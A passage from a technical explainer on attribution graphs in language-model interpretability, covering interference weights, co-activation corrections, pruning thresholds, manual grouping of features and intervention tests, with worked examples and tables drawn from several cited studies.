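Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a feature in the 18-layer model that promotes the names of games. The features most strongly connected to it, by size of virtual weight, include another for saying a game's name and one for Ultimate frisbee, but many of the others are hard to interpret or have no clear relation to games.

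To see whether this was typical, they sampled 1,000 features that were active on addition prompts and appeared in pruned graphs, taking equal numbers from each layer. They calculated all the weights into and out of these features and checked, over about 150 million tokens, whether the two features joined by each weight were ever active together. Most of the smallest weights joined features that were never active together, and so did a significant proportion of the largest positive weights, even beyond the 99.9999th percentile. In a dictionary of 10 million features, about 9,000 of the weights into and out of 1,000 features would still lie beyond that percentile.

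A weight between features that never appear together in 150 million tokens might still matter on some rare input. With an L0 of 88 and 10 million features, the average feature is active on one token in about 114,000, or about 1,300 times in the sample. If a source often switched its target on, the two would very probably have appeared together at least once. Many features are much rarer than average, though, and have far fewer chances to appear together. Ameisen and colleagues think the result suggests interference in the 18-layer model but doesn't prove it. They exclude large negative weights from this argument, since a strong negative weight may itself be why two features never appear together.

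### Correcting the weights with co-activation

If large weights between features that never meet are the problem, one remedy is to multiply each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly its two features are active together. Ameisen and colleagues use two versions. The expected residual attribution (ERA), which Dunefsky and colleagues had also computed, is

$$V^{\mathrm{ERA}}_{st} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(a_t > 0)\, a_s\big]\, V_{st},$$

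where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all tokens in a dataset and $\mathbb{1}(a_t > 0)$ equals 1 if the target is active and 0 if it is not. The target-weighted version (TWERA) is

$$V^{\mathrm{TWERA}}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st} .$$

Suppose a target feature is active on one token in 10,000. Source A has a weight of 2 to this target but is never active at the same time, so its ERA and TWERA are both zero. Source B has a weight of only 0.1 but an activation of 5 whenever the target is active. Its ERA is $0.1 \times 5 / 10{,}000 = 0.00005$ and its TWERA is 0.5. The ERA is tiny because the target is rarely active, which does not affect the TWERA. TWERA also counts tokens more heavily when the target is strongly active, because weak activations are often polysemantic.

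When Ameisen and colleagues sorted the game feature's connections by TWERA, many more of the top ones made sense. The other game-name feature and the Ultimate frisbee feature stayed near the top, and many unrelated concepts dropped out. The virtual weights therefore contained useful information that interference had obscured.

However, besides removing interference, TWERA gives high values to some extremely small virtual weights because the two features are so often active together. In the example above, TWERA ranks source B above source A, although B's weight is a twentieth of A's. *Circuit Insights* (2025) argues that TWERA can diverge widely from the transcoder's own weights and depends on the dataset used to measure co-activation, which makes it less reliable for interpreting the weights themselves.

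Evidence is mixed on how well these corrections pick out the weights that matter. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* measures a weight's effectiveness by its influence on the output probabilities, and finds this measure quite similar to a modified form of expected attribution. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) ranks the weights of a toy network designed by Olah and colleagues, sets all but the top-ranked ones to zero and measures the loss. A ranking learned by optimisation gave the cleanest results, while raw virtual weights and TWERA both had trouble with the interference weights.

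Both corrections handle inhibition especially poorly. If a source reliably switches its target off, the two are never active together, so ERA and TWERA are both zero however strong the negative weight is. Suppose a target has a threshold of 5 and receives an input of 7 from other features and $-4$ from one source. The total is 3, so the target is inactive. An attribution that counts only active targets is zero for this source, even though the target's activation would be 7 without it. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* avoids the error by recomputing each target's activation without the weight. That calculation is practical in a one-layer model, but according to the paper, its measures do not scale well to the largest models.

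Attribution graphs for single prompts have the same limitation because they leave out inactive features. Ameisen and colleagues found that in Haiku, features for well-known people suppress features for being unable to answer a question. A graph of a prompt about Michael Jordan would not include the suppressed features. They found these features by comparing that prompt with one about "Michael Batkin", an unknown name, and looking at features active on either prompt.

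### Two-digit addition

Virtual weights are much easier to read when researchers study only the features that a narrow task uses. Ameisen and colleagues gave the models all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with numbers from 0 to 99, and kept the features that were active on at least 10 of them. In the 18-layer model, this left 2,931 features, which form about 4.3 million pairs instead of 47 trillion. Most edges in the resulting graph were interpretable without any correction for co-activation.

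For addition, a grid showing a feature's activation for every pair of numbers fully describes what the feature does on that task. Some features respond to one of the two numbers. Others act as entries in a lookup table, such as a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. A third group represents properties of the sum, such as ending in 5. For 36 + 59, the lookup feature for 6 and 9 promotes sums ending in 5, while a less precise path estimates the size of the answer, and together they give 95.

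The lookup features are there because of a limit on what one step can compute. Before the threshold, a feature's total input is one amount that depends on the first number plus another that depends on the second. Write this total as $h(x,y)$. Then

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4).$$

Suppose a feature reads the two numbers directly, so that its input is the sum of a contribution from each number. Its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 then have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two inputs are above the feature's threshold, at least one of the other two must be as well. The feature therefore cannot respond to every pair that adds up to 5 without also responding to a pair that adds up to 4 or 6. The model needs an intermediate step, which the connections into and out of the lookup features provide.

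So virtual weights can reveal real structure even with a dictionary of millions of features. But addition is an unusually favourable case, and even here Ameisen and colleagues at first mislabelled features when they looked only at examples of text that activated them. For instance, they took a lookup feature for 6 and 9 to be a feature for sums ending in 5. Most language tasks have no grid that would expose such a mistake.

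A readable graph of addition may also not reflect how the model organises the computation. Lindsey and colleagues point to evidence from other researchers that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs of the same task show lookup features and do not seem to recover the helix. Training rewards a sparse dictionary for preserving information, but not for preserving the geometry of the model's representations.

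### Sparse graphs from activation statistics

Some researchers find sparse graphs between features without pruning attribution graphs, but the edges in their graphs mean something else. *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features*, a 2026 conference paper, examines which features are statistically dependent on each other after accounting for all the other features. If feature A predicts B and B predicts C, then A and C will be correlated, but A may not improve a prediction of C that already uses B. In that case, the graph would connect A to B and B to C, but not A to C.

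The method first selects candidate neighbours for each feature. It then predicts the feature's activation from the candidates' activations using the LASSO, a regression that penalises the total size of the coefficients and so sets many of them to exactly zero. Finally, it compares the surviving edges with those found in randomised data. The method produced sparse, modular graphs that were stable under resampling when applied to public autoencoders for Google's Gemma models, on web text and on a biology dataset. Neither the similarity of decoder directions nor the raw correlations between activations explained the graphs well.

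The post *preliminary results on building graphs from saes* gives counts for a similar procedure on one layer of Gemma 2 27B. The autoencoder had 131,000 features, about 134 of them active per token. Over 30 resamples, the procedure found 57,047 edges at least twice, compared with about 2,000 expected by chance. Only 302 edges appeared in all 30. The graph is very sparse, since the features form more than 8 billion possible pairs.

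Its edges join features in the same layer, where neither feature is an input to the other. They come from observed activations, not from the model's weights. The post describes the result as a refinement of the correlations between features.

This kind of sparsity can also occur when the computation is dense. Suppose the activations of 50 source features are always proportional to one another, and each feature contributes a small amount to the same target. An attribution graph shows 50 edges, and deleting all of them could switch the target off. But a regression can predict the target equally well from any one of the 50, and the penalty on coefficients favours using only the most active one.

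A similar regression can connect features in different layers. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, predict the activations of later features from those of earlier ones, again with a penalty that removes weak connections. They aim to find which components influence which others, and explicitly do not claim to measure the causal effect of each edge. They acknowledge that the penalty removes weak dependencies even when they are real. A short list of edges from this method is therefore not evidence that the model uses few connections.

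## Pruning a graph until a person can read it

Yin and colleagues' penalty removes weak dependencies while the graph is being built. With attribution graphs, researchers usually compute the edges first, then rank nodes and edges by how much they affect the output and delete the lowest-ranked ones. Ameisen and colleagues published a ranking procedure that several later papers reuse, and its details determine which connections a reader sees.

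### Ranking the nodes

The procedure ranks each node by its influence, the share of the effect on the output that passes through the node along any path. It starts from the same rescaled edges that give the average path length, in which each node's inputs add up to 1:

$$A_{ts} = \frac{|A_{s\to t}|}{\sum_{r}|A_{r\to t}|}.$$

If $A_{ts}$ is 0.6, source $s$ supplies 60 per cent of the input to target $t$, counting positive and negative contributions alike. The matrix $A$ holds the strengths of the one-edge paths, $A^2$ holds the summed strengths of all the two-edge paths between each pair of nodes, and so on. The sum over paths of every length is

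$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The series ends after a limited number of terms because edges never run backwards, so no path can go round in a loop. A node's influence is the entry of $B$ that links it to the output. A graph usually has several output nodes, one for each likely next token, and the procedure averages over them, weighted by their probabilities.

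In an invented graph, the output receives 6 from feature F1, 3 from F2 and 1 from F3, so their shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. F1 receives 4 from input X and 1 from input Y. F2 receives 2 from each input, and F3 receives 1 from X alone. The influence of X adds up its three paths to the output:

$$0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.73 .$$

| Node | Influence | Running total | Share of all influence so far |
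|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.73 | 0.73 | 36.5% |
| F1 | 0.60 | 1.33 | 66.5% |
| F2 | 0.30 | 1.63 | 81.5% |
| Y | 0.27 | 1.90 | 95% |
| F3 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 100% |

The influences add up to 2 because every path in this graph passes through two nodes before it reaches the output. In general, the total equals the average path length. A concept that passes through ten features in a row takes up about ten times as much of the total as one that reaches the output through a single feature, even if both contribute equally to the output. So a graph that keeps 80 per cent of the influence does not necessarily explain 80 per cent of the output.

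### Cutting nodes, then edges

By default, pruning keeps about 80 per cent of the total influence. The published pseudocode sorts the nodes by influence and keeps them while their cumulative share is at or below the threshold. A threshold of 0.8 keeps X and F1 but drops F2, even though F2 supplies 30 per cent of the output's input, because including it would raise the share to 81.5 per cent. A threshold of 0.9 keeps F2 and drops only Y and F3.

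*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), a study of whether language models plan their words ahead, describes the rule slightly differently. Its version keeps the smallest number of top nodes whose combined influence reaches the threshold, which would retain F2 at 0.8. In a graph with thousands of nodes, one node at the boundary rarely makes much difference.

The pseudocode drops Y at both thresholds because it does not exempt input nodes. Read literally, it would also drop the output, whose influence is zero because no path leads from the output to itself. Any working version must therefore exempt at least the outputs. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, ranks input nodes together with features and exempts only the error nodes. The input nodes survived in every graph it reports, usually at or near the top of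 the ranking. But each of these nodes combines the inputs from many positions, so it is less likely to be pruned than a single word of a prompt.

After cutting nodes, the procedure renormalises the remaining edges and scores each one by multiplying its share of the target's input by the target's influence. It keeps the highest-scoring edges that together account for about 98 per cent of the total score. In the example with a threshold of 0.9, the four remaining edges run from X to F1 and F2, and from F1 and F2 to the output. Their scores are 0.67, 0.33, 0.67 and 0.33, so all four are needed to reach 98 per cent.

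Normalising again after the node cut hides the inputs that were removed. F1 got a fifth of its input from Y before the cut, but afterwards X appears to supply all of it. The 98 per cent is likewise a share of what survived the node cut, not of the original graph.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore use two scores that treat pruned nodes as error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that still comes from nodes in the graph, weighted by the node's influence on the output. With a threshold of 0.8, the output keeps 60 per cent of its input and F1 keeps 80 per cent. Their weights are 1 and 0.6, so completeness is about 0.68. The replacement score is 0.48, the strength of the only unbroken path left, from X through F1 to the output. Completeness is usually higher because it gives partial credit for a node whose inputs are only partly in the graph.

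### What the thresholds cost

Ameisen and colleagues report how the threshold changed the graph for one prompt, in which the 18-layer model had to complete an acronym.

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 27 to 55 nodes raises completeness by 0.12. The next 82 nodes raise it by 0.13, and the 99 after that by only 0.04. The most influential nodes therefore contribute much more than their share, but the table shows no sharp cutoff after which the remaining nodes stop mattering. In a graph of 55 nodes, 30 per cent of the input to the important nodes comes from error nodes or from nodes that pruning removed.

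Ameisen and colleagues set the pruning thresholds by hand, trying to preserve important paths while keeping the graph small enough to interpret, and they call their choice arbitrary. The defaults typically reduce the number of nodes about 10 times and the number of edges about 500 times, though this depends on the length of the prompt. Removing nine in ten nodes removes about 99 per cent of the possible pairs of nodes, so pruning nodes probably accounts for most of the reduction in edges, and pruning edges for a further factor of about five.

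Even so, a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The estimated 20-token graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 4,700 feature nodes, would shrink to about 470 nodes and 11,000 edges. The average feature would have about 23 inputs instead of 1,200, but there would still be too many connections for a person to follow them all.

Influence is concentrated in a small share of the nodes, since a tenth of them is usually enough to keep 80 per cent of it. If influence were spread evenly, keeping 80 per cent would take 80 per cent of the nodes. In the Haiku example, an average surviving node would have about 36 times the influence of an average deleted one, though the 4,230 deleted nodes would together still hold about a fifth of the total.

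### How the defaults became a convention

The same thresholds now appear in work on quite different models. Hanna and Ameisen use 80 per cent for nodes and 98 per cent for edges in their graphs of five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, which range from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They build the graphs with *circuit-tracer*, a public software library introduced by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), who describe an unpruned graph as "dense and difficult to understand". The library prunes a graph before displaying it. Users can set the thresholds themselves, and one example in the paper uses 80 and 95 per cent, but the command-line version defaults to the original 80 and 98 per cent.

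The software also limits a graph to 7,500 feature nodes, which a 75-token prompt reaches at 100 active features per token. Beyond that limit, it leaves out the features it estimates to be least influential, so on long prompts some pruning happens before the graph is complete. Hanna and Ameisen use the same limit because larger graphs take up too much memory.

Mazur and colleagues applied the same thresholds to FLUX.1[schnell], a model that generates images by gradually removing noise. It processes the text prompt and the image in two streams that exchange information through attention. Each graph explains the input to one feature at one position and one denoising step, so it covers only a small part of the generation process.

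The graphs of 86 features, 51 from the image stream and 35 from the text stream, had the following median sizes.

| Stage | Nodes, image feature | Edges, image feature | Nodes, text feature | Edges, text feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 10,356 | 1,442,714 | 4,092 | 1,302,581 |
| Summed over positions | 900 | 272,805 | 1,010 | 421,750 |
| Pruned | 310 | 16,297 | 493 | 61,240 |

The raw graphs were already incomplete because Mazur and colleagues limited each one to 1,000 backward passes, which took a median of 40 minutes on a high-end graphics processor. They merged the features left untraced into special error nodes, then combined all copies of a feature at different positions into one node.

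A graph of 310 nodes has about 48,000 pairs of nodes, and 16,297 edges connect about a third of them. In a graph with 493 nodes and 61,240 edges, about half the pairs are connected. After pruning, these graphs are much smaller but still densely connected, so most of the gain in readability comes from having fewer nodes.

The text graphs start out smaller than the image graphs but end up larger after pruning, because their influence is spread more evenly and it takes more nodes to reach 80 per cent of it. The size of a pruned graph also depends on how much of the graph was built before pruning, which is limited by the computing budget. In a test on 30 features, raising the budget from 500 to 1,500 backward passes increased the average pruned graph from 317 to 652 nodes with the same thresholds.

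Mazur and colleagues also measured how closely the edges entering the explained feature add up to its input. Without any cut-offs, the sum would be exact. Pruning raised the average discrepancy from 7.9 to 12.4 per cent for image features and from 5.1 to 9.1 per cent for text features. The error nodes are a bigger problem for image features, where they supply about 30 per cent of the input, compared with 3.5 per cent for text features.

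The small pruning loss can understate how much pruning removes. The measure covers only the edges that enter the final feature, so it leaves out losses further back. It also uses signed sums, so deleting a contribution of +3 and another of −3 registers as no loss. On some features pruning reduced the discrepancy, which Mazur and colleagues attribute to how the measure works, not to a better explanation.

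### What a pruned graph can hide

Suppose a feature gets 20 units of input from one source and 0.1 from each of 800 others, 100 in total. The large source supplies only a fifth of the input, although its arrow is the only one a reader would notice. A rule that keeps 80 per cent of the influence has to keep 600 of the small sources as well as the large one, so the graph is fairly faithful but unreadable. A rule that keeps the 50 largest sources would produce a readable graph that accounts for only about 25 per cent of the input.

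Pruning is harder when contributions cancel. Suppose a target receives +6 from source A, −5 from B and +1 from C, for a total of 2. C supplies only a twelfth of the input in absolute terms, so it ranks last and is the most likely to be pruned. But removing it would halve the total, from 2 to 1. When large contributions nearly cancel, a small one can make a large difference to the total. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative values to zero instead of taking absolute values, but the ranking would then ignore B, even though B reduces the target's input.

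Mazur and colleagues combine positions, which can hide cancellation before the ranking begins. A feature that raises the target by 5 at one position and lowers it by 5 at another gets an edge weight of zero. They found no sign that this was the main limitation for the features they studied. They also store a map of where each feature is active, but it does not recover the separate contributions.

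Pruning may also remove some kinds of feature more than others. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied transcoder features that closely match a single neuron of the original model. In the late layers of Google's Gemma 3 4B, these features made up 56 to 61 per cent of the nodes, whether the pruned graph had 10 or 100 features per token. In early layers their share was lower, and it fell further with heavier pruning. A heavily pruned graph can therefore represent the mix of features fairly in late layers but underrepresent these neuron-like features in early ones.

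Some mechanisms are active on nearly every prompt of a certain kind, and whether they appear in the graph depends on how the researcher defines the output. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should be completed with "an accountant". Features for the planned word "accountant" helped the model choose "an" over "a", but carried only a small part of the total influence. They think much of the rest passes through features that recognise the need for an article and promote "a" and "an" together.

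An influence ranking places those general features high, although they don't explain the choice between the two words. The *circuit-tracer* library can also trace the difference between the scores of two tokens. Features that promote both words equally would have no direct effect on that difference, so they could drop out of the graph, although the model would probably not produce an article without them. Both graphs are correct, but a reader who sees only one could easily misjudge what the model needs to give its answer.

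### Grouping what is left by hand

The diagrams in papers on attribution graphs are much simpler than the pruned graphs. They show a few labelled boxes joined by arrows, and each box, called a supernode, stands for a group of features that play a similar role on the prompt.

In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features are active on "Digital", and they respond to the word in different cases and contexts. For this prompt, only the word's first letter matters, and the three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so the diagram shows them as one box. They might belong in separate boxes for another prompt.

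Ameisen and colleagues group features by the contexts that activate them, by the output tokens they promote or by their connections, depending on the claim they want to illustrate. They generally want the members of a group to promote one another and to have effects of the same sign on later nodes. They also tried clustering features automatically, by decoder direction or by their pattern of edges, but no automatic method produced all the groupings they needed.

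A group can include features that seem out of place. In a graph about the basketball player Michael Jordan, Ameisen and colleagues grouped features for the name "Michael" and for other celebrities with a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to "Michael Jordan". The grouping is defensible because all of these features contribute information about Jordan on this prompt, but the group's label leaves out most of what some of them do on other prompts.

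Feature splitting is one reason to group features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. The features also seemed to become less general as the dictionary grew. Without grouping, graphs for different prompts would therefore show the same tendency to say "during" as different nodes. Grouping these features makes their common role visible, but the researcher decides which features share it.

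The post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* cites an estimate that analyzing a graph takes an experienced person about two hours per prompt. As the post describes it, the person inspects features, groups them by intuition and revises the groups by trial and error. The post proposes testing features on prompts about chosen concepts and grouping them by their measured responses.

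Ameisen and colleagues "intentionally do not measure the sufficiency of these subgraphs", that is, whether their final diagrams are enough to explain the model's answer. The diagrams often leave out necessary but uninteresting parts of the graph, such as features that recognise a prompt as a maths problem, so a low score would be hard to interpret. The paper suggests that future work could compare families of similar prompts and set aside the features that all of them share. The completeness of 0.70 for the acronym prompt was measured on the 55-node graph, and no such figure exists for a diagram drawn from it. Readers usually see only the diagram, so the reported score is little help in judging it.

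The better way to check a diagram is to change the features in a box and see whether the model responds as the arrows predict. This tests the arrows shown but can't reveal what the diagram omits.

### Comparing methods at a fixed size

Pruning to a budget fixes the size of the graph, so ways of choosing features can be compared by the share they explain at the same size. This is harder with a threshold, which fixes the share of influence and lets the size vary. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) compares methods under a budget, using public cross-layer transcoders for two small models, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and Google's Gemma 2 2B. The budget, $K$, is the maximum number of feature activations a method may keep on each prompt, counting a feature separately at each token.

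One of the tasks is indirect object identification, in which a model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to" with "Mary". Chen and colleagues ran the replacement model with only the kept features and compared its next-token probabilities with the original model's. They measured the difference using KL divergence, which is zero when the two agree exactly.

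The simplest method keeps the features with the largest activations. Another changes one feature at a time and keeps those with the largest effect on the output. A third, CLT-RelP, passes relevance scores backwards through the model in place of ordinary gradients. Chen and colleagues' own method, feature attribution patching (FAP), compares the prompt with a corrupted version and estimates the effect of each feature from a gradient:

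$$S_f = \sum_{\ell} \Delta a_f \, (d_f^{\,\ell})^{\top} g_{\ell} .$$

Here $\Delta a_f$ is the difference in the feature's activation between the two prompts, $d_f^{\,\ell}$ is the direction it writes at layer $\ell$, and $g_{\ell}$ is the gradient of the task score at the point where the feature writes. One backward pass is enough to score every feature. A variant called FAP-Synergy also evaluates pairs of features near the cut-off.

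| Method | Llama, K = 50 | Llama, K = 200 | Gemma, K = 50 | Gemma, K = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest activation | 1.59 | 1.32 | 1.29 | 1.18 |
| Changing one feature at a time | 1.26 | 1.22 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CLT-RelP | 1.32 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| FAP | 1.33 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| FAP-Synergy | 1.22 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.52 |

At 50 features, changing one feature at a time does about as well as the best alternative. Beyond 50, its results barely improve, while those of the gradient methods improve a lot. This is surprising, because changing features one at a time measures real effects that the gradient methods only estimate.

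Chen and colleagues traced the problem to redundancy and compensation. When they changed a single feature, others often made up for it, and the output did not change. On average, only about 185 features per prompt in Gemma and 255 in Llama had any effect on their own. The rest tie at zero, so with a budget above about 200, the method chooses among them at random. A gradient still gives these features different scores, because it measures how the output would respond to a tiny change before anything can compensate.

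The pairwise variant is meant to find features that matter only together. If $M$ is the share of the model's behaviour that a set of features restores, the synergy of features $b$ and $c$ is

$$M(\{b,c\}) - M(\{b\}) - M(\{c\}).$$

Two features that each restore 0.05 alone but 0.30 together have a synergy of 0.20, and a ranking by individual effect would probably drop both. Two redundant features that restore 0.40 either alone or together have a synergy of −0.40. In Llama, Chen and colleagues found a layer 0 feature for words starting with J that FAP would have cut. It had a positive synergy with a later feature for given names and a negative synergy with a feature for "Jacob", which seems to carry some of the same information.

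This correction helped mainly when few features were kept. On the names task, FAP-Synergy with 50 features roughly matched FAP with 75, and by 200 features the two methods performed almost the same. The differences between the better methods at 50 features are small compared with the variation between prompts, which has a standard deviation of about 0.4 for Gemma and 0.6 for Llama.

It took about 4,000 randomly chosen active features to match what FAP achieved with 100. Chen and colleagues conclude that a tiny core of features carries the relevant computation and that the vast majority of active features are redundant. The 40-fold gap is strong evidence that features differ greatly in importance, but both selections fall far short of the original model. With 100 features, FAP recovered only 34 per cent of Llama's preference for the correct name over the wrong one, and 39 per cent of Gemma's.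 With 200 features, it recovered 43 and 55 per cent. So a graph small enough to read can contain the most important features for this simple task, while about half of the model's preference still depends on features outside the graph.

Smaller selections also contain features that are easier to describe. On a task about completing code documentation, Chen and colleagues had a language model describe each kept feature, then tested whether text written from the description alone activated the feature. The average score for FAP on Llama fell from 0.73 with 50 features per prompt to 0.63 with 100, and the drop on Gemma was similar. Pruning therefore makes a graph easier to read partly by removing features that are harder to explain, so the quality of the labels in a small graph is a poor guide to how well people could understand the features left out.

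## What interventions show about the connections in a graph

Pruning ranks the connections of an attribution graph using the local replacement model, which is guaranteed to match the original model only on the unmodified prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve near one point but becomes less accurate farther away. They therefore treat a graph as a source of hypotheses, which they test by changing a feature in the original model and measuring the effect on later features and the output.

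The test has to use the original model because, as Mazur and colleagues point out, an experiment inside the replacement model agrees with the graph by definition. They ran the same kind of check on their image generator. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a graph in which a feature for Texas becomes active before the model answers "Austin". When researchers suppress that feature and put in one for California, the model answers "Sacramento". The features come from the transcoder, but the original model produces the answer, so if the transcoder had misrepresented the computation, some of the effects it predicted would probably fail to appear.

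### Why the first effect is almost guaranteed

In a typical experiment, Ameisen and colleagues multiply a feature's activation by some factor and change what the feature writes over a chosen range of layers. Within that range, they hold the MLP outputs at precomputed values, and they keep the attention patterns from the unmodified run. Simply adding the feature's direction at every layer could count its effect twice, because the model's own response to a change at layer 2 may already include what the researcher adds at layer 3.

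Suppose feature A has an activation of 4 and a weight of 2 to feature B, so the graph shows an edge of 8. Setting A to zero lowers B's input by 4 × 2 = 8, the same multiplication that gave the edge. Ameisen and colleagues write that with attention fixed, direct effects are "nearly forced to be confirmed", and they are certain to appear if the patched range extends to the layer where B reads its input.

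Suppose the graph has A exciting B, B exciting C, and C raising the probability of some word. Inhibiting A will lower B whatever the model's mechanism is, so the real test is whether C and the word's probability also fall. They will fall only if the model's own neurons pass the change along as the transcoder predicts.

In a test like this, Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition circuit mostly behaved as predicted. On 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6. This suppressed the lookup features for 6 and 9 and the features for sums ending in 5, but left the features that estimate the size of the answer mostly intact. The model answered 98 instead of 95, with the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91.

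These tests are coarse because Ameisen and colleagues usually change a whole group of features at once and check only whether the effects go in the expected direction. They also try several layer ranges and use the one with the largest effect. Such choices can greatly affect results. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that scores for how well a circuit reproduces a model's behaviour were highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant details of the ablation method.

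### How well a graph predicts many interventions

Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and recorded how much the activation of each later feature changed. The Spearman correlation between these changes and the graphs' influence scores was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical.

That is good evidence that influence tracks something in the original model, though the figure probably overstates the graph's accuracy a little. Each ablation covered the feature's own layer and the next two, and a target inside that range receives only the direct effect, which is close to guaranteed. The comparison also used absolute values, so a pair could count as a success even if the graph predicted excitation and the model showed inhibition.

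The scatter plots for three of the prompts contain relatively few pairs with low influence and a large ablation effect. This supports pruning, since a connection ranked near the bottom is seldom important by itself. It is weaker evidence about the combined effect of hundreds of weak connections, because each ablation removes only one source.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the local replacement model as a whole. They made the same change at one token in it and in the original model, then compared the resulting changes layer by layer. One layer later, the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, which means the part of one change perpendicular to the other was about 0.6 times as long as the whole change. As errors compounded over further layers, the direction gradually became less accurate and the size could become catastrophically wrong. They suspect the size errors arise because the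 local replacement model does not recompute its normalisation. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar directional accuracy.

This matters for pruning because influence scores sum over paths of every length, and the longest paths depend on the least reliable predictions. Still, influence predicted the effect of an ablation on the model's output better than direct edges did, and both were better predictors than the feature's activation. Multi-step paths are therefore informative, at least for ranking. Independent evidence is scarce. In their September 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues found no standalone audit of the faithfulness of cross-layer transcoders or attribution graphs comparable to the audits of sparse autoencoders.

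### Why zeroing a feature is often not enough

If a graph showed the few connections that produce an answer, setting their source features to zero should usually change the answer. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original activations. When they added a feature that was inactive on the prompt, they often used activations well above its usual level. They suspect their interventions capture only part of each mechanism.

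In the acronym prompt, multiplying the activations of the features for saying a word with A in second place by −1 had only a minor effect on the answer "DAG". That group contained a single feature, whereas the group for saying D first contained six. Multiplying the single feature's activation by −5 did have an effect, but this changes what the feature writes by six times as much as deleting it would. No feature in the dictionary can have a negative activation on real text, so the experiment puts the model in a state that the dictionary cannot describe.

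Dense connections could produce this pattern. In an invented example, a target feature with a threshold of 50 receives 20 from one prominent source and 2 from each of 40 others, for a total of 100. Zeroing the prominent source leaves 80, so the target stays on. To switch the target off, a researcher would have to multiply that source's contribution by a factor below −1.5, which brings it below −30.

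Ameisen and colleagues similarly find that the concepts they care about in their graphs are usually "smeared across multiple features", and that each feature receives many small inputs, which makes it hard to summarise what activated it. But the need for negative factors doesn't prove that the connections are dense. Error nodes may carry part of the same concept, and the fixed MLP outputs block some of the knock-on effects. Other features may also compensate, as Chen and colleagues found when they changed features one at a time. Zeroing the 40 weak sources together would be a more direct test.

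A feature can also be active and have a sensible label but have almost no effect on the answer. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) describe two features for "green" that are active on the same token of a prompt asking for the colour of grass. The features are in similar middle layers and have similar top examples and promoted words. Inhibiting one changes the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other changes nothing. The two connect to different later features, and the ineffective one connects mostly to features for hexadecimal colour codes. When the prompt asks for the hex value of green, inhibiting that feature changes the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF.

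Goel and colleagues then asked a language model, Opus 4.7, to pick the effective feature in each of ten groups of three to five lookalikes. They scored the rank it gave the correct feature from 0 (first) to 1 (last), so random guessing averages 0.5. The score was 0.457 when the model saw only the top activating examples. It improved to 0.381 with a list of downstream features, ranked by virtual weight corrected for co-activation (TWERA), and to 0.355 with the promoted words as well. Connections therefore contain information about causal effects that descriptions of single features lack, but even the best score is closer to guessing than to a perfect ranking. The sample is small, and Goel and colleagues describe the work as preliminary.

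### Features just below the cutoff

The edges discussed so far join features that are active on the prompt. An intervention can also switch on features that were inactive, and a standard graph has no nodes for them. Li measured how often this happens between SAEs at neighbouring layers of small Pythia models. Most of the SAEs are TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ highest-scoring features.

A feature's margin is how far its score must move, with the other scores held fixed, before the feature enters or leaves the selection. In the invented example below, $k = 2$, and an intervention on an earlier feature lowers Q's score by 0.1 and raises R's by 0.1.

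| Later feature | Score before | Score after | Activation before | True activation after | Standard prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Q | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 0 | 2.9 |
| R | 2.9 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |

The standard graph has the right derivative for Q but gets its activation almost entirely wrong, because Q leaves the selection. The graph also predicts no change in R. Li measures a prediction's error as the size of the mistake divided by the size of the true change, so predicting no change scores 1. The standard graph scores 0.98 here.

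Li's margin graph uses the same derivatives but selects again at the end. If $p$ is the list of scores before the intervention, $\widehat{\Delta p}$ the predicted changes in them, $a$ the activations and $P$ a mask that keeps only the features active beforehand, the two predictions are

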